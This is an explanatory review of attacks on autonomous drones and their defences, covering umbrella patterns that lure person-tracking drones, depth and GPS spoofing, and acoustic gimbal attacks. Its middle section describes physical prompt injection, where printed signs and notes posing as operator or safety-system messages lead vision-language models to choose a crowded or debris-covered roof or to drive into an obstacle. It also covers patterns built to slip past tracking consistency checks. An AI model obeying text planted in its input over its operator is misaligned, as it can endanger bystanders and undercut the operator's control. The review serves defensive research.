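The best evidence from real flights concerns drones that follow people. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026, describes an attack on this feature, which manufacturers sell under names such as Active Track.

The user selects a person on the screen. The tracker stores the image of that person as a template, searches each new frame for the best match, and returns a box with a confidence score. The guidance program keeps the box centred and flies the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. When the person walks away, the box shrinks, so the drone advances until the box is back to that size.

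An attacker can mislead a drone that is tracking a person by opening a patterned umbrella towards it. The pattern makes the tracker lock on to a small part of the umbrella with high confidence. The drone reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer.

The size of the effect follows from the camera equation. Suppose the drone starts at distance d₀ from a person of height s, so it tries to keep the box f × s / d₀ pixels high. The pattern shrinks the box to a fraction r of its proper height. At distance d, the box is then r × f × s / d pixels high, and the drone stops advancing when

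r × f × s / d = f × s / d₀, which gives d = r × d₀

If r is 0.5, a drone that starts at 10 metres settles at 5.

If r is constant, the drone eventually stops approaching. Pulling it from 10 metres to half a metre would take an r of 0.05, a box one-twentieth of its proper height. Xie and colleagues instead designed patterns on which the box covers less and less of the umbrella as the drone approaches and its camera picks up finer detail. They call this progressive distance-pulling. For example, if r falls from 0.5 to 0.2 by the time the drone reaches 5 metres, the drone keeps approaching because its stopping point is now 2 metres.

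The paper's own definition of the shrink rate does not fit this formula. Xie and colleagues define it as the area of the box divided by the visible area of the umbrella, but their proof treats it as a ratio of lengths. Halving an area multiplies each side by √0.5, or about 0.71. Writing R for the ratio of areas, the formula should be

d = d₀ × √(R × A_u / A_p)

where A_u is the umbrella's visible area and A_p is the area of the box that would normally surround the person, both seen from the same distance. If those areas are equal, an R of 0.5 brings the drone from 10 metres to 7.1, and reaching 5 metres takes an R of 0.25. The paper's statement that a shrink rate of 0.5 halves the distance is therefore correct only if the umbrella covers half the area of the person's box. This error affects predictions from recorded video, but not the distances that the researchers measured outdoors.

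### Results on recorded video

Xie and colleagues first added their patterns digitally to videos of people opening umbrellas. They counted a frame as a success if the box lay inside the umbrella, covered less than a set share of it, and had a high enough confidence score. They then averaged the success rate over many values of the size and confidence thresholds. This average is useful for comparing patterns, but it doesn't measure the share of drones that an umbrella would fool.

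For comparison, the researchers also tested an umbrella with a photograph of the person on it, which can be made without any knowledge of neural networks. The table gives the average success rates for four trackers: the newer MixFormer and three versions of the older SiamRPN.

| Tracker | Photograph | Pattern without progressive pulling | Pattern with progressive pulling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
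| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN (AlexNet) | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN (ResNet) | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN (MobileNet) | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

The photograph did slightly better on average than the simpler pattern and beat both patterns on the AlexNet tracker, so the paper's claim that its method consistently outperforms a photograph is too strong. But the photograph works best for one person in one place. When both the person and the location were new, its success rate fell to 12.6%, compared with 34.0% for the progressive patterns.

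Patterns made for one tracker did poorly on the others, with an average success rate of 4.0% for the progressive patterns and 13.1% for the simpler ones. The simpler pattern made for MixFormer transferred best, at 18.2%. It looks roughly like a standing person, which may explain why trackers with different designs responded to it.

The umbrella also has to point at the drone. In simulation, the patterns worked almost as well when the aim was up to 10 degrees off, but much less well at 30 degrees. Distance was less of a problem. Xie and colleagues filmed printed umbrellas with a phone, and the patterns worked well at 20 metres, about the limit at which many consumer drones follow people. On the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, a one-metre umbrella is 142 pixels across at 5 metres and 36 pixels across at 20 metres, the same as a 2-metre roof decal from 40 metres. A successful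 attack draws the drone closer, which makes the umbrella clearer to the camera, whereas a vehicle patch has to work from wherever the drone happens to be.

### Tests with a moving camera

Xie and colleagues tested the whole loop with a white-box attack on a drone they built with an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano as its onboard computer. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, and stopped when the box had returned to its original size. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres.

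The researchers measured success by three distances. A net gun can catch a drone at 9 metres, a known light-projection attack on stereo depth cameras has a range of 6 metres, and a person can hit the drone with the umbrella at half a metre.

| Tracker and pattern | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MixFormer, simpler | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer, progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
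| SiamRPN (ResNet), simpler | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN (ResNet), progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN (AlexNet), simpler | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN (MobileNet), simpler | 100% | 85.7% | 0% |

The half-metre results are the most informative because some trials began within 9 metres and so met the net-gun criterion before the attack had any effect. Reaching half a metre from even the nearest starting point requires an r of about 0.08, which only the progressive patterns achieved. This fits the prediction that a pattern with a constant r leaves the drone hovering at a distance.

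Carrying the drone makes the test easier for the attacker, because a person walks steadily and stops when the box is the right size. A flying drone tilts as it accelerates, can overshoot, and may lose the target. The trials also used the same person and location as the videos the researchers used to design the patterns. With only seven trials per pattern, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%.

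### Three commercial drones

The tests on commercial drones were black-box attacks during real flights, with ten flights per drone. Of the umbrellas tested, only the one with the simpler, person-shaped MixFormer pattern succeeded.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 60% |
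| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 80% |

During one flight of the Mini 4 Pro, the controller's screen showed the tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flew forwards at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5 metres per second. In separate demonstrations, the researchers caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella.

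To check whether any umbrella would have the same effect, the researchers repeated the test ten times with a plain black one, and none of the drones reacted. An umbrella with a similar mix of light and dark areas to the patterned one also failed to make the drones approach. These results are good evidence that the pattern itself caused the drones to approach.

The success rates are much less certain, since six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The figures also don't show that the Mini 4 Pro is safer than the smaller drones. Xie and colleagues suspect that it has better checks on its tracking, but it also started six times farther away. It would have needed an r of about 0.04 to come within half a metre, whereas the other two needed only 0.25. The same pattern also failed to bring the researchers' own drone that close.

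The university's announcement, *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* (Bell, 2026), confirms that the researchers reported the weaknesses to DJI and HoverAir before publishing. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives the companies' responses. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, asked DJI for comment, but its article contains no reply.

### Why three consistency checks failed

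One defence is to check the tracker's output for implausible results, such as a person who suddenly moves like a car. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks, which other researchers had developed for autonomous vehicles. They also made adapted patterns, designed to fool each tracker without triggering the check.

PercepGuard uses a small network to classify an object by the shape and movement of its bounding box over the last ten frames, and raises an alarm if the result is not a pedestrian. It doesn't compare the contents of the box with a real person, so the adapted pattern defeats it by producing a box with human proportions that shrinks gradually, as it would around someone walking away.

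VOGUES also checks that the tracker is following a person. A separate object detector has to find a person in roughly the same place as the tracker does. A pose estimator locates the body's joints, and another network checks whether they move as a human's would. To evade these checks, the attacker needs a pattern that fools the tracker, the detector and the pose estimator at the same time.

The table shows how often the alarms sounded, averaged over the four trackers.

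| Check | Normal following | Ordinary umbrella | Unadapted pattern | Adapted pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time against the adapted pattern. Its main problem is that an ordinary umbrella set it off even more often, probably because the umbrella hides the body from the detector and the pose estimator. The drone therefore can't use an alarm to distinguish an attack from a person carrying an ordinary umbrella.

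VOGUES's developers had not released the network that judges body movement, so Xie and colleagues trained a replacement. They also adapted the system to follow a single object. The original system might perform better or worse than the version they tested.

An alarm that cannot identify the cause could still be useful if the drone stopped moving closer in response. Ignoring only the suspicious frames would slow the approach but not prevent it, because the drone could still advance on the other frames. Stopping for several seconds after every alarm would also fail, because a tracker running at 20 frames per second with a 3.7% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms every four seconds. The drone would need to wait for a run of alarms before stopping, and the effectiveness of that approach would have to be measured.

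VisionGuard forecasts a drone's speed from its recent flight and raises an alarm when the actual speed differs too much from the forecast. It relies on attacks causing jerky movement, which often happens when an object detector succeeds in one frame and fails in the next. Trackers produce smoother results, and a drone that smoothly approaches an umbrella moves much like one following a person who is walking away.

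In a flight simulator, VisionGuard missed the attack at every alarm threshold that Xie and colleagues tried, including some so sensitive that normal following triggered the alarm. However, they tested only one attack sequence, which lasted about 13 seconds and involved movement along a straight line. The explanation for the failure is convincing, but one sequence is not enough to estimate how often VisionGuard would fail.

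On recorded video, adapting the patterns to evade the checks did little to reduce their success rate. Patterns adapted to PercepGuard had an average success rate of 57.3%, and those adapted to VOGUES 48.0%, compared with 53.6% for the unadapted progressive patterns. But these tests assumed full knowledge of the tracker. The umbrella that fooled the commercial drones was not one of the adapted designs, so Xie and colleagues did not demonstrate a single umbrella that both fools a commercial drone and avoids the alarms. PercepGuard could still be worthwhile against an attacker without access to the drone's tracker, since it flagged 78.0% of cases with the unadapted MixFormer pattern.

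### Measuring the distance another way

It is difficult to make the tracker itself harder to fool. Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training method for single-object trackers, because most work on such training concerns classification. One existing defence repairs images for trackers, but it has to calculate gradients during flight. Xie and colleagues judge it too slow for a drone, which could lose its target in the meantime.

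DroneXL suggests checking the camera against satellite positioning, motion sensors or depth sensors. Satellite positioning and motion sensors would not help much by themselves, because they measure how far the drone has flown but not whether the person has walked the same distance in the same direction. A depth sensor would address the weakness directly, because a pattern printed on an umbrella doesn't change the umbrella's distance from the drone.

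The drone would compare the camera's distance estimate with the sensor's. When the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction r of its normal size, the camera estimates a true distance d as d / r. At 5 metres with an r of 0.5, the camera's estimate is 10 metres and the sensor's is 5. Suppose the drone stops approaching whenever the camera's estimate is more than 30% above the sensor's. The lowest r an attacker can use is then 0.77, which brings a drone from 12 metres to 9.2. Even this loose check would keep the drone just outside the 9-metre range that Xie and colleagues assume for a net gun.

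The sensor would have to work at the full following distance and measure the right object. It also adds weight and cost, and an attacker may be able to deceive it too, as the section on false depth readings explains. According to DroneXL, the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so a software update could not add this protection to existing units. On level ground, software could estimate distance less precisely from the drone's height and the downward angle to the target, because that angle steepens as the drone approaches at a constant height. Xie and colleagues tested neither approach.

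A minimum distance is a simpler rule, but it also needs an independent measurement. If the drone calculates the distance from the size of the box, the pattern will make it overestimate the distance. The limit also has to suit the product. The Neo and the HoverAir follow from about 2 metres, so a limit of 1.5 metres could prevent collisions but would leave them well within reach of a net. A surveillance drone that normally follows from 20 metres could have a limit above 9 metres and avoid both dangers.

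These measures would limit how close the drone comes, but it also needs a safe response when its sensors disagree. The main options are to hover, climb or return control to a person. The section on protections discusses the fallback controllers that carry out these responses.

### Harmful and protective uses

Police forces and border agencies use drones that follow people, and Xie and colleagues warn that suspects could use the umbrella to capture or crash these drones. Criminals could also study a captured drone's weaknesses and prepare further attacks. Xie told Bell that operators should reconsider using such drones in public, security or law enforcement settings if the drones are this easy to control.

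The same umbrella could protect someone from a stalker's drone. If the tracker only loses its target, the pilot can select the person again, but capturing the drone could end the pursuit and provide evidence, such as flight logs that help identify the pilot. In an interview for Magill's *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (2026), Alfred Chen, one of the study's authors, called the discovery a "double-edged sword". He said that becoming the father of a girl had made protection from drone stalking feel especially important to him.

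The evidence only partly supports using the umbrella for protection. It brought the Mini 4 Pro within net-gun range in six of ten flights, and the person would still need a net gun and good aim. Xie and colleagues also list drones that carry explosives or weapons among the threats people might defend themselves against, but pulling such a drone closer could put the person in greater danger.

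## Can written signs give orders to a drone that uses a language model?

Written signs can change the decisions of a drone that uses a language model, at least in simulation. In the main study, a sign on a dangerous roof made a simulated drone choose that roof in 92% of runs. None of the studies described here flew a real drone, but printed signs misled models that send commands to small ground vehicles.

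### How an image and a task become a decision

The trackers in the last section return a box and a score. A vision-language model takes images and text and returns text, so it can answer a question such as which of two roofs is safer to land on. The developer writes that question and any standing instructions in advance, as a prompt. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the model as three connected parts:

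y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here p is the prompt. The function f_t cuts it into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The vision encoder, f_v, turns the camera image I into lists of the same kind. The language model, f_l, takes all the lists and produces the answer, y. Ordinary software then reads the answer, for example "left", and sends the flight controller a destination.

Any words in the picture enter through f_v, along with the roof and the people on it. Those numbers don't record who wrote the words or whether they have any authority. The developer can't simply tell the model to ignore all written words, because some signs should change what a vehicle does. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car with orders to drive ahead. The car should stop for a "Road Closed" sign and ignore a billboard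 that reads "turn right", but both reach the model as pixels.

Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) explains that the operator's instruction stays unchanged and the attacker's text arrives with the data the robot collects.

### Where these models run

Burbano and colleagues list three uses for a language model on a drone: interpreting the surroundings, such as the weather; checking whether an object matches a description; and planning what to do next. A conventional controller carries out the plan.

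The largest models run in data centres, so a drone that uses one needs a network link. GPT-4o, one of the two models in the CHAI study, is available only through OpenAI's servers. The other, InternVL2.5, has 8 billion weights, and the researchers ran it on a desktop computer with a workstation graphics card. Such a computer could serve as a ground station. At 8 bits each, the weights would take up about 8 GB. They would not fit on the smallest Jetson Orin module but would fit on the larger ones, though the model might take a long time to respond.

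The examples in these studies are research systems, and it is unclear how many drones in service use such a model. *AutoFly* (2026) describes a model that navigates a drone from camera images and brief instructions, and presents delivery and search and rescue as possible future uses. Burbano and colleagues write that several commercial controllers allow these models to control a drone, but the work they cite connects ChatGPT to flight-control software in a simulator. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that slow responses still keep such models out of safety-critical control in driving.

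### What the CHAI study tested

The attacker in the CHAI study can put up a sign but cannot touch the drone or its software. The attacker also knows the developer's prompt and can test signs on the model beforehand. Testing beforehand is realistic if the model is widely available, but knowing the prompt is less realistic if it is private. The attacker designs the sign in two stages. First, another language model proposes short phrases and uses the test results to propose better ones. Then a search program looks for the combination of phrase and colours that works on the most images.

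The researchers tested the signs on three tasks. In the landing task, the drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one with the attacker's sign on it. In the identification task, a system called CloudTrack looked for a police car, and the attacker put lettering on a civilian car. Both tasks used simulated images. In the driving task, a system called DriveLM chose a car's next action. This task used photographs of real streets, with the signs added digitally.

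The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Vehicle identification | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL2.5 often made the dangerous choice even without a sign, so its results overstate the attack's effect. In the driving task, the sign made that choice only 18 percentage points more common. GPT-4o made almost no such mistakes without a sign and was much easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability.

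GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 72.8% of the time on the images used to design the signs. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1%, which probably comes from an earlier version of the paper.

Wording mattered more than colour, but colour still made a large difference in the landing task. The best phrases fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time in plain black and white and 72.8% of the time after the colour search. A hastily written sign is therefore a much weaker threat in that task than one with optimised colours. In the identification task, plain lettering already worked 86.5% of the time.

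That result is less surprising than it looks, because a person looking down from a distance might also believe the lettering that marked the car as Santa Cruz police. Both that lettering and the "Safe to land" sign in the closed-loop landing test are false statements, not orders, so a filter that searches for commands could miss them.

The researchers ran the closed-loop test in AirSim, a drone simulator, with one clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered one in 92% of runs with the sign. The view and lighting changed during the flight, but every run used the same two roofs and the same flight path, so the result is weak evidence of how often the sign would work elsewhere.

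The physical test used a small robot car with a second robot blocking its way. The researchers printed signs, fixed them to the second robot or beside it, and photographed the scene with the car's camera from different positions and in different light. GPT-4o output the command to go ahead 87.8% of the time with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5% with the sign beside it, and 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL2.5, the figures were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. These percentages count the models' decisions on photographs, not collisions. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision, but its recommendation was still to go ahead because the sign suggested it was safe.

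### How far away a sign works

Ling and colleagues tested signs with printed instructions against a ground vehicle that sent its camera images to a server, where one of six models chose the next movement. The signs worked 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers did not need to know what the user had asked, but their signs addressed the system by its assigned name. They counted an attack as successful whenever the target word appeared in the answer, so a model that quoted the sign while refusing to follow it would count as fooled.

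The attack weakened quickly with distance. GPT-4o followed the sign 93% of the time at 1 metre, 82% at 3 metres and 36% at 5 metres. The rate fell to 12% at a viewing angle of 60 degrees, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the attack as highly robust to viewpoint.

A drone is usually much farther than 2 metres from a sign. With the same camera, a sign must be 20 times as wide at 40 metres to look as large as it does at 2 metres, so a 30-centimetre sheet would have to be 6 metres wide. An attacker could fit a sign that size on a roof they control but could not hold it up in the street. A sharper camera or a zoom lens would let smaller signs work.

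### Which texts the models follow

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed 20 notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They photographed the scene and asked three models for a plan, without moving the arm. The notes worked in 29.4% of trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.0% on GPT-4o and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model had 1,800 trials, but these were ten repeats of 180 combinations of note, scene and command, so they provide less evidence than 1,800 independent trials would.

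Notes that resembled ordinary labels, such as "Common drop zone", never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. When the operator's command spelled out the full sorting rule, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 19.2% to 31.8% and Gemini's from 21.3% to 41.2%, partly because some notes could now replace the rule.

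In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models complied consciously. But the required answer format put the explanation after the decision, so the explanation shows that the model had read the note but doesn't show how the note affected the decision.

Qwen mentioned the notes in its explanations less often than Gemini and GPT-4o did. When it did mention a note, it followed it only about 21% of the time, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. The paper also attributes Qwen's resistance to inattention because, it says, Qwen complied every time it mentioned a note, but the paper's own counts contradict this.

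A more capable model is not necessarily safer, because being better at reading signs helps an attacker as well as the drone. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for wearable cameras by adding text to digital images. Larger models were generally easier to mislead, though the Claude models were an exception, and stronger reasoning did not reliably help.

### Ignoring or removing the text

The simplest defence is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore any written instructions in the scene. Another is to find the text in the image with character-recognition software and cover it before the model sees it. Samarakoon and colleagues tested both, as well as a third defence in which a second call to the same model checks whether the plan fits the operator's command. The table shows how often the notes still succeeded.

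| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering the text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning helped GPT-4o least. Two notes still misled it every time when the command included the full sorting rule. The second check uses the same photograph, so the note can mislead it too, and some notes about safety passed it.

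Covering the text worked perfectly, with no measured loss of ordinary performance, but the test task required no reading. The researchers warn that a robot that has to read shelf or medicine labels would perform worse. A drone might be unable to read a house number for a delivery or a warning on a landing pad. Ling and colleagues tried a looser filter that covers only suspicious words. It preserves more useful text but stops fewer attacks, because a sign can work without an obviously malicious word.

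Burbano and colleagues object to two simple defences, though they did not test any defence themselves. Accepting instructions only from authenticated people works in a household, where the owner can list everyone, but not on a street or in a disaster zone. Removing all text would stop an autonomous car from reading a sign held up by a road worker.

### Judging each sign

Chang and colleagues therefore measured how often a system follows misleading text and how often it follows helpful text. They built a defence that calls a model three times. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules to decide whether they are helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan.

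The researchers' most detailed comparison used GPT-4o to edit images, where a helpful text might be a copyright notice. A filter that removed all embedded instructions blocked every misleading text but also every helpful one. The three-call defence let through at most 5.3% of the misleading texts and kept 81% to 100% of the helpful ones, depending on the wording of the attack. Results on simulated household tasks were similar for most models, but one small model, DeepSeek-VL, followed only 38% of the helpful texts even with the defence.

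The evidence from physical settings consists of individual cases. A real robot arm using an undefended GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint, while the defended version raised an alert. In a recreation of the CHAI rooftop scene for drones, an undefended Qwen model chose the occupied roof, while the defended one detected that the people on the roof contradicted the sign and chose another roof. This was a single scene, and the camera image showed that the sign was false. A false notice that an empty roof is closed for repairs would be harder to detect, because nothing in the image would contradict it.

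A wrong judgment also has serious consequences in this design, because once the second call classifies a sign as helpful, the system ignores the user's instruction and plans from the sign alone. A safer rule might let a sign make the drone more cautious, for example by stopping or asking its operator, but never send it somewhere new. An attacker could still interrupt the flight with a false warning.

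Three calls in sequence also take longer than one, and the drone keeps moving while they run. It could hover while it waits, but not if the emergency is a failing battery, because hovering uses power.

### Checks that do not read

A limit enforced outside the model can block a dangerous action whatever is written on the sign. Before a landing, separate software could use a depth sensor to look for debris and an ordinary detector to look for people, and reject the roof if it found either. Neither check reads text, so the drone could still use genuine signs. However, the checks require extra hardware and computing, and they would sometimes reject a safe roof.

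Such a check suits the landing task because the drone can detect people and debris without reading any text. It would help little in the identification task, because a drone can follow the wrong car safely. For that task, the drone could ask its operator to confirm the match or compare the number plate with a record. None of these studies tested an independent landing check against a misleading sign, although such a test could be run in AirSim and compared directly with the 92% result.

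## Can false depth, position or motion readings mislead a drone?

Researchers have used false readings to mislead drones in flight, by shining light into their depth cameras and by attaching a sound source to the aircraft. The evidence on false satellite positions comes mainly from simulations and from data altered inside the drone.

Attacks that falsify sensor readings differ from printed patterns and signs, which the camera records correctly but the network misinterprets. If a depth sensor reports that a wall 7 metres away is 21 metres away, even a navigation network that makes no mistakes will still steer the drone towards it. Better training won't fix this, so the drone needs a better sensor or a second measurement. The distinction is less clear when a neural network computes the depth, because the attacker is then fooling one network to mislead another.

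### How two cameras measure distance

Many drones judge distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects:

depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

The baseline is the distance between the lenses. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 metres, a disparity of 12 pixels gives a depth of 700 × 0.12 / 12 = 7 metres.

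To find the disparity, software compares each small area of the left image with areas along the same row of the right image and picks the best match. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write C(x, d) for the mismatch at point x if the disparity is d. On a pattern that repeats every s pixels,

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), for any whole number n

If the stripes on the wall repeat every 8 pixels, disparities of 4, 12 and 20 fit about equally well. They correspond to depths of 21, 7 and 4.2 metres.

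The error persists as the drone approaches. The disparity and the stripe width, both measured in pixels, grow in the same proportion, so if the software keeps choosing the same wrong stripe, the false depth stays at three times the true depth. A drone that stops when the reported depth falls to 3 metres would stop 1 metre from the wall.

### Patterns that shift an obstacle

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can control the false depth with simple repeating patterns. They trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two images. Small distortions from these steps probably determine which of several near-identical matches the system picks.

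Researchers tested two standard matching algorithms (BM and SGBM), three neural networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch), and SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They also tested two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. A vehicle can brake unnecessarily if an obstacle seems too close, or collide with it if it seems too far away.

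In a driving test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*. Half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving program. In the simulator CARLA, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h. No drone flight appears in the paper's abstract or the university's account, so the danger to drones is an inference from their use of similar cameras.

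Stripes do not fool every network. When Xing and colleagues added a patch of plainly repeated texture to street images, the network RAFT-Stereo estimated its distance as 7.1 metres, close to the true 7. Adding regular horizontal and vertical gaps between the repeated elements raised the estimate to 14.1 metres. Their final patches also fooled a RealSense camera in physical tests. *Illusion of Depth* did not include RAFT-Stereo, so its results don't contradict these. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that patches optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly across nine stereo models, and that searching among structured patterns worked better.

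Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and developed their own, which uses similarity scores to detect and suppress false depths. For traditional algorithms, the software detects repeating patterns and avoids choosing a wrong match. For neural networks, the researchers changed the models. An ordinary fence can cause the same error without an attacker, so the software only needs to check whether a depth is reliable, not whether someone caused the error deliberately. Because the fence is still there after the drone discards an unreliable depth, the drone has to treat that area as a possible obstacle, which could make it stop often near fences and tiled roofs.

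### Light in the depth cameras

An older attack did work on a flying drone. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) aimed two lights at the lenses of a stereo camera so that a different light dominated each image. The software treated the two bright spots as one object. The researchers calculated that lights 4 metres away could create a false obstacle 0.43 metres from the camera. Reflections inside the lenses could have a similar effect.

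A DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 stopped in mid-flight and did not move forward even when the pilot pushed the control stick. It drifted off course in a mode that follows a person and steers around obstacles.

The paper gives a maximum range of 15 metres at night and 8 metres by day. At 15 metres, however, the false obstacle appeared 16 metres away, too far to trigger the drone's avoidance system. The researchers' criterion was a false obstacle within 6 metres, which the attack met only up to a range of 13 metres in that night-time experiment. They ran the daytime tests at 4,000 lux, much dimmer than direct sunlight, and warn that brighter light, fast flight or high altitude can defeat the attack. The patterned umbrella described earlier could draw a drone into range.

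### False satellite positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals. According to *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), these signals are weak at ground level, public and unprotected. A transmitter on the ground can therefore imitate them, which is called spoofing, whereas jamming only drowns them out.

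GPS interference is common near Russia's Kaliningrad region. In 2025 Lithuania's communications regulator was recording about 350 disruptions to aircraft navigation and 600 deceptive signals a week, according to diena.lt's *Kaliningrado GPS slopinimas kelia chaosą*. The report also describes a man who lost a drone over the Baltic when its GPS signal disappeared, which sounds more like jamming than deception. In 2026 Lithuania described how Russia was steering Ukrainian drones onto allied territory, according to Livingstone's *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026).

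A flight controller does not simply accept the satellite position. Its position filter, usually an extended Kalman filter, predicts the drone's position from the motion sensors and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measured position − predicted position)

K sets how much weight the filter gives the measurement. If the prediction is 100 metres along a route, the receiver reports 101 and K is 0.1, the new estimate is 100.1 metres. PX4, a widely used flight-control program, rejects a measurement that is too far from the prediction. A sudden jump of 50 metres would normally fail this test. A slow drift can pass, because each correction pulls the estimate towards the false position and keeps the next gap small. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes the same gradual drift in ArduPilot, a rival program.

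Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, shifted the PX4 autopilot's position estimate by about 1 metre per second in simulation without triggering its alarm. In a different simulator, they applied a drift of that size to a navigation network that received a depth image and the distance and direction to its destination. The destination was 150 metres away, with an obstacle at 100 metres. The network flew the drone around the obstacle when there was no drift, but into it when the drift was applied.

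A false position alone does not explain the crash, because the depth image still showed the obstacle. Jung and colleagues argue that the destination figures strongly influence the network's output because they enter the network near it. A better network might have avoided the obstacle and then arrived at the wrong place. The researchers report only a few example flights and no success rate, and they never ran PX4 and the network together. A real attacker would need to know the drone's true position, for instance from radar.

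### Sound that moves the camera

The gyroscope in a drone contains a tiny vibrating weight, and sound at the right pitch can shake it. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of virtual-reality headsets, describes the effect on motion sensors as a simple sum:

measured motion = true motion + A × false motion from the sound

where A depends on how much of the sound reaches the sensor. The sensor takes readings too slowly to follow the vibration, so the vibration can look like a slow rotation, much as a wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly.

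If this false rotation enters the position filter, the drone's estimate of which way is down will be wrong. A one-degree error makes part of gravity look like a sideways acceleration of 0.17 metres per second squared. Without correction from satellites or cameras, the position estimate would be more than 8 metres off after 10 seconds, and a network that uses it would plan from the wrong place.

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) attacks a different gyroscope, the one in the motorised mount (gimbal) that steadies the camera. The attack makes the gimbal compensate for a rotation that isn't happening, which swings the camera away. Tracking relies on the target moving only slightly between frames, so the network may lock on to another person nearby.

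In simulation, the attack made five trackers on two types of gimbal switch to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials, and either switch or lose the target in 93.6%. More advanced trackers were not safer. DaSiamRPN, which is designed to ignore similar-looking objects, switched in more than 92% of trials with each gimbal. The paper describes switching as negligible without an attack, but one tracker switched in 11.1% of normal trials and another in 17.6% of trials with gusty wind. Filming at 60 frames per second instead of 30 made the attack less effective because the camera moved less between frames.

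In tests with a real commercial drone, the overall success rate was 95.5%. That figure combines flights with bench tests. In flight, the sound source was fixed to the gimbal's housing. The researchers sent sound through the air only on the bench, so the flight results apply to someone who can tamper with the drone, such as a dishonest maintenance technician, and not to a person on the ground with a loudspeaker.

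### Comparing sensors that fail in different ways

A second sensor helps only if the same attack doesn't mislead it too. Zhou and colleagues tested a RealSense camera that also projects an infrared pattern to measure depth. The false obstacle remained, probably because the attackers' light washed out the infrared pattern. The researchers did not test lidar.

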